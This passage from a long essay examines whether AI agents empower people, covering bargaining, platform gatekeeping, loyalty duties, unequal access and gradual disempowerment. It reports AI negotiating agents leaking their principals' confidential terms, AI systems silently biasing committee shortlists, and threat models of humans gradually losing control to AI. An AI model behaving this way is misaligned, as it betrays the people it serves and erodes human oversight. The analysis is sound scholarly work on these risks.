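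Suppose a factory would gain £2 million a year by polluting more, but this would do £300 of harm to each of its 10,000 neighbours, or £3 million in all. If the law allows the pollution, the neighbours could each pay the factory £250 a year to refrain. The factory would get £2.5 million instead of £2 million, and each neighbour would be £50 better off. The deal won't happen if organising it costs each neighbour £60 worth of time, but it will if AI agents cut that cost to £1.

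Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition in a nanosecond and naming a price that they refuse to lower. This is the kind of commitment that worried Acemoglu, but here the people making it could achieve nothing alone. Tenants could try it too. A company with several thousand flats can ignore one tenant who threatens to leave, but would have trouble ignoring three hundred.

A resident could hold out for an absurd sum. To prevent this, Krier proposes a bargaining club in which everyone privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, the software makes one offer for the group, and everyone receives the same price. He argues that people would then gain nothing by exaggerating, but if everyone has to agree, the person with the highest minimum sets the price and could raise it by asking for more. Krier also suggests taxing people on the price they name, which would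 deter bluffing but would be hard on someone with severe asthma who really needs a high price to put up with the fumes.

A more serious problem is that bargaining reflects what people can pay. If the factory's neighbours could raise only £150 each, it would refuse their £1.5 million and pollute, although the £3 million harm to them exceeds its £2 million gain. If the law gave the neighbours a right to clean air, the factory would have to offer them £3 million to pollute, which is more than polluting is worth to it, so they would keep both their air and their money. Krier acknowledges that initial rights affect who ends up richer, and he leaves the choice of those rights to democratic politics. He also proposes that governments or charities fund basic agents for people who can't afford one, much as public defenders represent poor defendants.

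Even then, easier bargaining can create new problems. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to lower the costs of search and contracting but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to understand. They treat the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question. Job applications illustrate the congestion. A reader commenting on Krier's essay observed that AI has made it trivial to send tailored CVs in bulk, which makes matching people to jobs harder. When applicants tailored CVs by hand, employers could infer something about how much they wanted the job.

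### Getting past the platforms

Online platforms keep their users partly because leaving takes a lot of work. A seller has years of reviews on one site, and a family shares its photographs on another. Pattison and colleagues argue that an agent with access to several services can do much of this work, so that people can combine services without waiting for the platforms to cooperate. It could compare prices across shops or copy a seller's listings to a rival site. It could also choose what its user reads according to goals she endorses on reflection, whereas a platform might show her whatever keeps her scrolling. Agents could also find other customers with the same complaint and help them leave together.

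Pattison and colleagues propose three principles to make this possible. People entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent they have authorised. Platforms should disclose how they treat agents, and agents should identify themselves. Any restriction should serve a legitimate aim by the least restrictive means, and its harms should not exceed its benefits. Under these principles, a site could limit agents that overload its servers. Platforms told the researchers that an agent answering a single query may generate twenty times a human's traffic. A support group could exclude agents altogether, but a shop could not exclude them merely to stop its customers from comparing prices. Some platforms already block agents, so the benefits depend on changes in law or business practice as well as on better software.

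They reply to Mitchell and colleagues, who oppose fully autonomous agents, that the agents they defend have verified credentials and a limited scope. This addresses part of the safety objection, but it doesn't guarantee that users escape dependence on intermediaries, because someone who sends Meta's agent to a shop instead of using the shop's own search has only switched intermediaries.

### Disability as a test

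For some disabled people, the alternative to help from a machine is to wait for a carer. Even so, studies of assistive robots suggest that users don't always prefer the machine that does the most. In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (2012), Dae-Jin Kim and colleagues studied people with spinal cord injuries who used a robotic arm. Some directed its movements themselves, while others chose an object and left the movement to the software. The automatic mode took less effort, but the people who controlled the arm themselves were more satisfied. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked people with mobility impairments about feeding robots and found no preference for a partly autonomous robot over one with little autonomy.

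Satisfaction is an imperfect measure of empowerment, as Sen warned, and neither study covered agents that handle paperwork. Few people care about controlling how a benefits form is filled out as much as they care about choosing their next bite of food. But the studies do show that saving people effort is different from giving them control, even for people who find the effort hard.

Help with thinking raises a harder problem than help with movement. Traditionally, a guardian made decisions for someone with, say, a learning disability. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) instead recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to give them access to support in using it. This is the basis of supported decision-making. A supporter might explain a lease to a tenant in plain words, describe what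 would happen if she signed, and help her tell the landlord what she wants, but the tenant makes the decision. If nobody can establish what a person wants even after real effort, the UN committee that monitors the convention asks for the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not a judgement of her best interests.

An AI agent could do much of a supporter's work by itself. It could read a contract at any hour and explain the same clause as many times as needed. The person it supports would still make the choice, as in Acemoglu's adviser model.

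Supported decision-making also shows a weakness in Pattison and colleagues' comparison of an AI agent to the surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient. They argue that blocking the surrogate blocks the patient's own authority. But a surrogate decides because the patient can't, and disability advocates have long objected to surrogates for people who could decide with help. Screen readers, which Pattison and colleagues also mention, are a closer match for AI agents. A blind person chooses the software and directs it, and the law protects her use of it.

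### Personal superintelligence

Technology companies also argue that agents will empower people. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg promises everyone a superintelligence, an AI system far more able than humans, to help them pursue their own goals. He contrasts this with people in the industry who want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, leaving humanity to live "on a dole of its output". He repeated the argument in July 2026, and the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) quotes him asking whether the technology will be restricted to a few institutions or empower everyone.

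The view deserves an answer whoever holds it, since it lets individuals choose their own goals. But Meta has a commercial interest, because the statement predicts that glasses that see and hear what their wearers do will become people's main computing devices, and Meta sells such glasses. The statement also assumes that giving everyone a tool spreads power evenly. But if one company runs the agents of a billion people, it has some control over all of those agents, while each person has only one.

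### The duty of loyalty

A company that supplies an agent may have different aims from the person who uses it. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent also serves. For example, Zuckerberg has said that Meta will profit from Muse by "taking a small fee from transactions", which merchants are expected to pay. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* reports that he expects Muse to bring in more per user than Meta's existing apps, which make several hundred dollars a year from each American. Azhar, who likes to book flights directly with the airline, asks what will happen to that preference when the travel site Expedia is paying Meta.

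The law has long dealt with human agents who face such conflicts. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) takes the main duties from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. An agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, stay within the authority given, keep confidences, and be candid and diligent. The duty of loyalty bars the agent from representing the other side or taking payment from it without the principal's informed consent.

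A commission from a shop would normally breach this duty. Suppose a suitable hotel room costs £100 from a hotel that pays no commission, and an equally good one costs £108 from a partner that pays 5%. If the user books the partner's room on the agent's recommendation, the agent's supplier earns £5.40 and the user loses £8. A human agent who secretly took such a commission would have to hand it over to the client. Charging every shop the same rate would remove the reason to favour one partner over another, but the supplier would still gain when the user buys something she doesn't need. Meta is also considering a fee when Muse saves people money, which fits the duty better because Meta would earn it only when the user saves. Someone would still have to check the saving, since a seller can fake one by inflating the original price.

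Advertising creates a conflict of interest over what people tell an agent in confidence, as well as over what it recommends. If a tenant tells her agent that she is getting divorced, a loyal agent can use this to find her a smaller flat, but it wouldn't sell her name to removal firms. Meta says it won't share the details of Muse conversations with its advertising systems, though shopping through Muse could "indirectly" affect the ads people see.

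It is less clear who would owe these duties when the agent is software. A program has no legal personality, so the duty would have to fall on the company behind it. *AI Loyalty* (2020), by Anthony Aguirre and three colleagues, proposes a design standard under which a system is loyal to the degree that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, make the remaining ones transparent, and put users' interests first. This adapts the legal idea to products with many stakeholders, but a standard that comes in degrees is weaker than a duty. For example, a company could call its agent fairly loyal because it disclosed its commissions in terms of service that few users read.

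The AI AGENT Act, a draft American law that Senator Mark Warner released for discussion in June 2026, would go further. It would give agents enforceable fiduciary duties, which are duties to put the client first, and let customers of very large platforms bring an agent of their choice (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). If they chose Amazon's Alexa, Amazon would have to ensure that Alexa served them. The draft would also bar agents from advertising to people, or profiling them, with data gained while acting for them (Biometric Update, *US Senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*).

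Krier expects competition to mostly prevent agents from exploiting users, because users will abandon agents that do. That requires users to notice the exploitation, and a user who never saw the £100 room won't know that she overpaid. Leaving may also be harder than he thinks. He wants agents to learn their users' values and circumstances over many conversations, and someone who switches companies may have to start again unless she can take that knowledge with her.

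Even an agent with no shadow principal can fail the person it represents. Liu tested 17 AI models in simulated disputes with landlords, insurers and refund desks, and 48% of the deals they reached breached at least one duty of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Often the agent revealed the worst terms its principal would accept, and the simulated opponent then offered exactly those terms. Liu did not test the leading commercial models and used an opponent harsher than current AI negotiators, so the rate may not apply to products people use.

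People with little money are likely to depend on whatever agent is free. International Business Times' *10 Things You Must Know About Meta Muse, the AI Agent* reports that Muse's paid plans cost $20 or $100 a month and that Meta expects most users to stay on the free plan. Krier wants governments to fund basic agents, which would not need commissions from merchants. But council tenants and people appealing against benefits decisions would need an agent that the government pays for but doesn't control.

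## The case that ownership and bargaining power matter more than autonomy

Whoever pays for an agent may also control it, so some writers consider who controls an agent before they consider how much it does alone. Suppose two programs can each negotiate and sign a lease without human approval, which puts both at the highest of Feng and colleagues' five levels. One belongs to a tenant who works nights, and saves her a week of phone calls. The other belongs to her landlord, and refuses to renew the lease of anyone who has complained about damp. The programs are equally autonomous, but they differ in who owns them, whether the people they affect can refuse to deal with them, and who keeps the savings.

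On this structural view, autonomy still matters because it makes existing power easier to use. A landlord might never bother to look up every complaint if he had to pay a clerk to do it, but an autonomous agent can do it for less. His power still comes from owning the flats, so a rule that made him approve each refusal personally would slow him down but leave the tenant just as exposed.

### Availability, quality and quantity

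*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how unequal access to agents could become unequal power. It starts with availability, which is whether someone can use an agent at all. Access to a language model isn't enough, because an agent also needs software that lets the model plan and use tools, and few providers supply it. People who refuse to use agents on principle may also fall behind.

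Quality covers how well an agent reasons, how fast it works, how often it fails, which tools and databases it can use, and its disposition. An aggressive disposition may help an agent negotiate but make it bad at answering customers' complaints. Quantity is the number of agents that a person or organisation can run.

These advantages compound. A cheap agent might have a 10% chance of finding the tenant a suitable flat on a given day, and a better agent a 30% chance. If *n* agents search independently and each succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that at least one succeeds is *1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*.

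| | One agent | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap agent** | 10% | 65% |
| **Better agent** | 30% | 97% |

Better quality alone adds 20 percentage points, and greater quantity alone adds 55. Together they add 87, more than the sum of the two. Agents built on the same model tend to miss the same things, so ten real agents would help less than this. Sharp and colleagues also say that two people with identical agents may still get different results, because one has better equipment or more skill at directing them. Equipment and skill are conversion factors in Sen's sense, and equal access to agents doesn't equalize them.

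Sharp and colleagues think agents differ from earlier technologies that divided people, such as the internet. A computer makes its owner faster, but she can only do as much with it as her own time allows. An agent pursues her goals while she sleeps, and someone who can afford a thousand agents can pursue a thousand goals. Agents also compete directly. A tenant's negotiating agent may get worse results if her landlord buys a better one, whereas her laptop works as well as before if her neighbour buys a faster one.

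The claim of novelty seems a little strong. Rich people have always delegated to staff, and hiring a better barrister has always hurt the other side. Sharp and colleagues ask whether inequality between agents calls for stricter standards than inequality between lawyers, which societies already tolerate. The main change is how little each additional delegate costs. A landlord who wants to contest every deposit has to pay his tenth solicitor about as much as his first, but he can copy an agent for the price of the computing, which makes it worthwhile to fight over £80.

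Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that the size of these gaps in practice is mostly unknown. They suggest that researchers track the use of agents by income and region, and compare how free and paid agents perform on the same tasks.

### Agents as equalisers

The same technology could narrow gaps. Sharp and colleagues describe public agents that would fill in forms and claim entitlements for people who now miss out, consumer agents that would spot deceptive sales practices, and cheap agents that would let a start-up run operations that once took a large staff. A campaign group could use an agent to draft policy proposals. Better models may also bring diminishing gains on many tasks while running costs fall, so that most people can afford an agent that is good enough.

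Whether a modest agent is good enough depends on the task. A benefits form doesn't get harder because someone else has a better agent, so a modest one that fills it in correctly gives the claimant nearly everything she needs. In bargaining, though, the result depends on the gap between the two sides. Other people's agents could also come to matter in tasks where they don't now. If a benefits office redesigned its service around agents, people without one would be worse off than before anyone had them. And if companies used thousands of agents to flood a public consultation, a resident who wrote one good letter would have less chance of being heard.

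Sharp and colleagues connect this to Rawls's primary goods, such as income, which help people pursue almost any idea of a good life. An AI agent may become a similar good, since a person can use it to run a business, contest a fine or organise a choir. If so, its distribution is a question of justice and can't simply be left to the market. Sharp and colleagues discuss a policy called "universal basic agency", which would entitle everyone to an agent good enough to be useful, even if some people had better ones or more of them.

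Universal basic agency is a weaker standard than Rawls's. He allowed inequalities in income and wealth only if they worked to the greatest benefit of the worst off, whereas universal basic agency sets a minimum and doesn't limit the gap above it. A minimum is probably enough for filling in forms. For bargaining, someone would have to keep raising it as other people's agents improved, and the tenant could get a better agent for free every year and still be in no stronger a position against her landlord.

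### Withdrawn, repriced or redirected

The comparison with income fails in another way. The tenant's wages don't favour particular shops once she has them, but her agent stays connected to the company that runs it. Pettit's idea of domination suggests why even an excellent agent might leave her unfree:

1. A company dominates a person if it can interfere at will in choices that matter to her, even if it never does.
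2. The company that runs her agent can withdraw it, raise its price, or redirect it towards offers that suit the company, without having to justify the change to anyone.
3. If she depends on the agent for choices that matter to her, any of these changes would interfere in them.
4. So the company dominates her, however well the agent serves her today.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the third premise isn't obviously true. A café that closes early doesn't interfere with its customers. But in *Republicanism*, Pettit held that a pharmacist who sells an urgently needed medicine only on extortionate terms does interfere with the patient. An agent that recommends films is like the café, while one that has handled someone's benefits appeal for six months, and has all the letters and deadlines, is more like the pharmacist, especially a week before the hearing.

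Redirecting an agent can harm people who depend on it too little to be hurt by losing it or paying more for it. The tenant will notice if her agent disappears or doubles in price, and can then decide what to do. But if it starts putting partner landlords at the top of her list, she may never find out, and she will choose from the list as if it were unbiased.

The second premise depends on the law where she lives. A notice period before withdrawal, or an enforceable duty of loyalty, would make the company accountable to someone and its power less arbitrary. The argument is therefore about the terms on which people hold their agents, and doesn't show that depending on an agent is always domination.

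Economists would naturally reply that she can leave. The political theorist Robert Taylor gave a republican version of this reply in *Exit Left* (2017), arguing that competitive markets can protect people from domination. If customers can easily go elsewhere, a seller who treats them badly will lose them, so sellers have little arbitrary power over them.

Suppose a rival offers an equally good agent at the tenant's current price, but switching would take her a weekend of setting up accounts and explaining her affairs again, and she would pay £120 to avoid that work. If she expects to need an agent for another year, her current supplier can charge up to £10 a month more than the rival before leaving becomes worthwhile. If switching took no effort, any price above the rival's would give her a reason to leave.

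So competition protects her only if leaving is easy and she can tell that she is getting a worse deal. Krier's hope that users will abandon bad agents was weak on the same two points. Competition may also push every supplier in the same direction. If the free agents are all funded by commissions, a tenant who can't afford £20 a month can choose among a dozen of them and still not find one that works only for her. Alex Gourevitch's *From Slavery to the Cooperative Commonwealth* (2015) describes a similar complaint from nineteenth-century American labour reformers, who said that a worker could leave any particular employer but still had to work for one.

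Taylor can answer much of this, because he wanted governments to make leaving easier, with public money where necessary. But then the rules and subsidies that let people leave are what protect them, and the structural view was always partly about whether people can refuse.

### The companies that turned agents away

Changing suppliers also doesn't help a user whose shop or bank won't deal with outside agents. Sharp and colleagues warned that whoever controls the systems agents need, such as banks and software platforms, could become gatekeepers. By the autumn of 2026, several large companies had become gatekeepers.

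In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, a start-up whose web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that shops for its user. A district judge barred Comet from Amazon customers' accounts in March 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet* explains that the judge required permission from both the customer and Amazon, and Comet had only the customer's.

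An appeals court threw out the order in August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) explained that the assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser, sends them to Perplexity and receives instructions back, so Perplexity's computers never contact Amazon's directly. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and Smith held that the customer accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. He added that keeping the order would impair consumer choice. But he limited the ruling to the facts of the case, and in a footnote he left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service.

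Amazon did so within weeks. On 20 September it blocked Meta's agent, Muse, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Shoppers saw a notice saying they had agreed to conditions that an unauthorised agent violates. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) points out that Amazon complained only about Meta but enforced a contract that binds the shopper. The court had ruled that the shopper was the one acting, and Amazon could now hold her to that contract.

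Amazon reasonably complained that Muse didn't identify itself. Amazon's own agent for buying from other brands' websites does identify itself, and it lets those brands opt out. But Amazon also earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* (2026), and that business depends on people looking at Amazon's pages. Shopify, which runs online shops for other companies, agreed to let Muse complete purchases.

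Banks followed in October. JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup said that outside agents may not log in to customers' accounts, though both still let customers share data, but not the power to make payments, through approved services. Wells Fargo's new terms instead let customers use agents at their own risk, treat whatever an agent does as authorised by the customer, and allow the bank to end an agent's access at any time, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). A customer who relied on an agent to pay her bills would carry all the risk of its mistakes, and the bank could still cut it off. This closely matches the second premise of the domination argument, except that the bank holds the power rather than the agent's supplier.

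The security argument is serious, because an agent that logs in with a customer's password can do everything she can do. The bank also has no separate record of what the agent did. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, warned of perhaps thousands of "rogue agents". So far there is more evidence of the risk than of losses. International Business Times' *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* found that reports of agents ringing call centres and seeming to act independently did not establish widespread unauthorised transfers.

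Banks also have money at stake. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. If agents began moving this money to better accounts and the banks had to pay 3% to keep it, that would cost them about $47 billion a year, or nearly half their combined earnings, according to figures in The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026). Meanwhile, JPMorgan is testing Smart Cash, its own tool that moves customers' money to earn more, as The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) reports. The bank might therefore offer a customer much the same service that it stops an agent she chose from providing, but the bank would decide how thoroughly the tool searches for a better rate elsewhere.

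United Airlines joined them on 11 November, banning unauthorised agents from booking its flights directly or through travel agencies. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reports that the airline cited exposed passwords, unintended purchases and federal rules, including one requiring a human to confirm that a bag contains nothing dangerous. That rule is a reason to stop agents from checking passengers in, but not from buying tickets. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, had given a plainer reason the day before, saying that he didn't want "to create another middleman", according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. Southwest, a rival airline, built a plug-in that lets people book through ChatGPT.

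A defender of competition can fairly argue that customers who want to use an agent can take their business to Southwest or Shopify, and that companies blocking agents may change their minds if enough customers leave. Few people have also lost much so far. Engadget reports that agents placed 500 food orders and booked four rides on Uber in a week when the company handled 320 million trips and deliveries.

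But moving a bank account is harder than choosing another shop, and a traveller whose nearest airport has only one airline can't choose another there. Partnerships between agent makers and businesses could also replace open access. The commentator Steve Dempsey expects in The Journal that agents will buy only from approved retailers and compare only banks that have signed deals with the agents' makers. Such an agent would give its user plenty of help but few options.

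### Access rights, shared standards and public agents

One remedy is to make Pattison and colleagues' principle of access through authorised agents a legal right, with limits on what each agent may do. Companies already set such limits for people, as the fintech executive Theo Wasserberg observes in ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026). An employee may have a mandate to pay suppliers up to a set sum, with a second signature required for larger payments and a record of who approved what. Wasserberg sells financial software to businesses, but his comparison is a good one. If an agent could pay only the tenant's landlord and electricity supplier, most of the danger of handing over a password would disappear. A block on payments is easier to defend until banks have built such mandates.

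Access rights are hard to establish, though. A US rule issued in October 2024 required banks to share customers' data for free with third parties authorised by the customers. Bank trade groups sued the same day, a court stopped the rule's enforcement, and the regulator is now rewriting it. It is still undecided whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's representative. Fees matter because a bank that has to share data can still charge enough to keep third parties out. PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* notes that JPMorgan's dispute with Plaid, a company that connects financial apps to bank accounts, ended with a paid agreement. Shops could also let AI agents in and then adjust prices to the agents' disadvantage, a possibility that lawyers raised in The Daily Upside's *Amazon-Perplexity Lawsuit Heralds Start of Shop-Bot Wars*.

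Interoperability would make it easier to switch suppliers, because common technical standards would let any agent work with any service and let a user take what her agent has learned with her. In the earlier example, if this cut the cost of switching from £120 to £12, her supplier could overcharge her by only £1 a month. Sharp and colleagues think open standards could prevent gatekeeping, but a company that controls a standard could favour its own agents. Google has been recruiting retailers to its own protocol for purchases by agents, and Meta is developing one that would let companies identify when an agent is acting for a customer. It would be safer to have the standards written by a body that users and smaller companies can influence.

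The third remedy, which Krier also wants, is publicly funded agents. Sharp and colleagues leave open whether governments should supply an agent themselves or subsidise private ones. A single public supplier could lock people in and weaken competition, and governments have a mixed record with digital services. The state could also withdraw or redirect the agent, the same power that makes private suppliers worrying. For ordinary purchases, vouchers for any agent that meets a public standard seem better. For appeals against government decisions, an independent body with a long-term budget could pay for the agent, so that ministers couldn't cut funding because the agent won too many appeals.

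None of these remedies does much about one side having many more agents than the other. A landlord with a thousand agents keeps his advantage over a tenant with one good agent, even if hers is portable. Sharp and colleagues mention caps on the power of agents but warn that these could hold back innovation. It may be easier to change the rules under which the two sides bargain. For example, a law against eviction without cause would greatly reduce both what the tenant needs from her agent and what the landlord gains from his.

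### The criticism of empowerment talk

Some critics distrust the language of empowerment. In *The Will to Empower* (1999), the political theorist Barbara Cruikshank examined American programmes that set out to turn poor and marginalised people into active citizens. One of her cases was the self-esteem movement, which a Californian task force had promoted as an answer to problems such as crime and welfare dependency. If low self-esteem is why people are poor, they are expected to change themselves, and nobody has to examine their wages. She argued more broadly that empowering someone is itself an exercise of power, because the reformer decides who counts as powerless and what they should become.

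The same thing could happen with agents. A minister might give every tenant a free negotiating agent and, when evictions continue, tell the tenants they had all the help they needed. A benefits office might keep its forty-page form because software can now fill it in. In both cases, the institution would keep its power, and the tenant or applicant would become responsible for dealing with it well.

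This is a good reason to be suspicious of such policies, but it doesn't count against empowerment as Kabeer defined it. By her standard, a tenant with a clever agent and nowhere else to live has gained very little. Cruikshank's criticism is fair when a free agent is offered instead of a law against unfair eviction, but it mostly doesn't apply when the agent helps tenants enforce such a law. A tenant whose lease ends on Friday can't wait for housing policy to improve, and refusing her an agent because the real problem is structural would also leave her to deal with it alone.

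Cruikshank's broader point is harder to answer. Whoever designs a public agent has to decide what it does by default, such as whether it advises a tenant who is behind on rent to pay, dispute the debt or join her neighbours in withholding rent. A housing ministry would probably have it advise her to pay. Tenants could have a say in those defaults, for example through a tenants' union, and each could change her own settings, but somebody would still have decided which settings to offer.

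## The case that sensible delegation can add up to a collective loss of control

Tenants who each delegate sensibly to loyal agents can together lose power over their landlord. Suppose a building has 100 tenants, whose association gets repairs done because the landlord's managers dread facing a full meeting. A tenant who stays at home and has her agent file her complaints saves an evening worth £10 to her. But each absence weakens the association a little and costs every tenant 20p in worse repairs. She comes out £9.80 ahead, whatever the others do. If all 100 stay at home, each saves £10 but loses £20. The numbers are illustrative, and agents might organise the tenants better than the meetings did, as Krier hopes.

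Some researchers fear that something similar could happen to whole societies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. They argue that people could lose control even if every AI system does what its owner asks, without the sudden machine takeover or deliberate misuse that most accounts of AI catastrophe involve.

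### What institutions need from people

Kulveit and colleagues describe two sources of human influence over institutions. People steer institutions directly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people's work and cooperation to run, so they have to keep enough people fed, educated and willing to take part. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence probably matters more than direct steering, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

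In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers. Workers spend what they earn, which gives companies a reason to produce what workers want. If AI did most of the work, less of the money would reach workers, and companies would have less reason to produce things for them. Strikes would also lose their force against employers who could carry on without the strikers.

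States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that taxes its citizens' earnings has a reason to build schools, and one that relies on human police has to worry that they might refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems produced most of the wealth and ran the security forces, governments would have less reason to invest in their citizens or to avoid using force against them. Elections could continue, but a government would risk less by ignoring voters.

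Culture has also depended on people, because ideas used to spread only through them. A belief that ruined its followers therefore tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write, select and spread material themselves. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became part of the training data for later models, and other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a short prompt. This is weak evidence, since people did the posting and little harm followed, but a pattern of behaviour did pass from one machine to another without anybody planning it.

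The argument from dependence is incomplete, because an institution's need for people gives them power only if they can withhold what it needs. Slave economies depended completely on the labour of enslaved people, who still had very little influence. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have produced abhorrent results while relying on human labour, and claim only that this reliance limited how far things could go. Even so, a worker who has never been able to afford to strike has less leverage to lose than their account suggests.

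### Competition and shifted burdens

People might notice all this and still find it hard to stop. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes a hypothetical hammer company whose head has known her workers' families for years and doesn't want to replace the workers with robots. Then a competitor buys robots, and because most customers want the cheapest hammer, she has to automate or close. Governments could face the same pressure in war if their officers make decisions more slowly than an enemy's automated forces.

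Losses in one part of society can also spread to others. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on lobbying against limits to it and on advertising that makes it seem normal. Kulveit and colleagues add that a remedy may shift the burden instead of removing it. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone a basic income, our tenant can still pay her rent after losing her job, but she then relies for her income on a government that no longer needs her taxes. Citizens could respond by demanding more direct control over the government, but policy would then depend more on what they believe, which AI systems might also be shaping.

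People could grow richer even as their share of influence shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't meet their basic needs. They think this could end in human extinction, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. The milder outcome seems much easier to believe, because the extreme one also requires governments to let their citizens go without food or heating. A government can lose much of its need for taxpayers long before it becomes that indifferent to them.

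### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux, of the research organisation RAND, try to make this kind of loss measurable in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026). They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

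In an example that is not from RAND, a housing association's five-member committee decides by majority, so any three members can carry a vote. The ten possible groups of three are the minimal winning coalitions.

AI can reduce human influence here simply by replacing people, which Moon and Boudreaux call human disenfranchisement. If the association cuts the committee to three people because software has taken over some of its work, the committee is still all human, but any two members can carry a vote. Under AI enfranchisement, AI systems become members. The table shows what happens as they take seats on the original committee.

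| Seats held by AI systems | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

When AI systems hold two of five seats, people still have a majority, but all three must agree to win a vote without AI support. When AI systems hold three seats, they can win a vote on their own, and people need at least one AI vote to win.

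The count treats every coalition as equally likely to form, which may understate the change. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) explains that voting theorists measure a member's power by the chance that their vote changes the result. If all five members vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no, each has a 37.5% chance of being decisive. But two AI systems built on the same model might always vote together. Each of the three people would then have a 25% chance of being decisive, and the pair would have a 75% chance, because its vote decides the result unless all three people vote the same way.

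Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state in which one minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, and they treat this as the point at which the loss becomes irreversible. A country under a single human dictator also fits that description, so we can't determine whether people have lost power to machines or to one another by counting coalitions without looking at who their members are.

### Control over the options

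A committee can also lose control even when all its members are people. Suppose an AI system prepares the committee's shortlists, and the five members rank three ways of spending this year's budget as follows.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Repairs | Rent cut | New heating |
| Two | Rent cut | New heating | Repairs |
| One | New heating | Repairs | Rent cut |

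Repairs would beat a rent cut by three votes to two, a rent cut would beat new heating by four to one, and new heating would beat repairs by three to two. The software can therefore make any of the three win by choosing which two go on the shortlist. All ten minimal coalitions still consist only of humans, nobody has tampered with a vote, and the members may feel that they chose freely. Moon and Boudreaux call this AI agenda control.

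A human secretary could also bias a shortlist. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) notes that the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described power over the agenda in 1962. But an AI system could prepare shortlists for thousands of committees and bias them all in the same direction without anyone intending it. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux observes that people wouldn't know about the options that AI had excluded. AI might also change what the committee members want, and neither the shortlist nor the count would reveal it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in conversations with chatbots, suggests that if teams of people and AI with distorted values outcompete other workers, those values could come to guide much important work.

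Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision a system handles. A falling override rate is ambiguous because people also override advice less often when it improves. Giving the committee a few randomly chosen options discarded by the software each year would help members check whether it was leaving out any they would have chosen.

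Moon and Boudreaux also recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. On the housing committee, reserving three seats for people would preserve one all-human coalition but would do nothing about the shortlist. Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making, because people may lose the skills to take over, and removing AI from many connected systems would be expensive. Boudreaux says RAND is developing "agency audits" that would assess a new AI model's effects on human decision-making, much as existing tests assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks.

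### Who loses influence first

People who talk about humanity losing control can overlook how unevenly the loss would fall. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that most people's main source of power is their ability to do useful work. Rich people also have money, but at present they struggle to turn it into results because talented employees are rare and hard to identify, and many care more about their own projects than about pay. An investor could copy a talented AI system as many times as they could afford. AI that made workers easier to replace would therefore also make rich people's money more useful to them.

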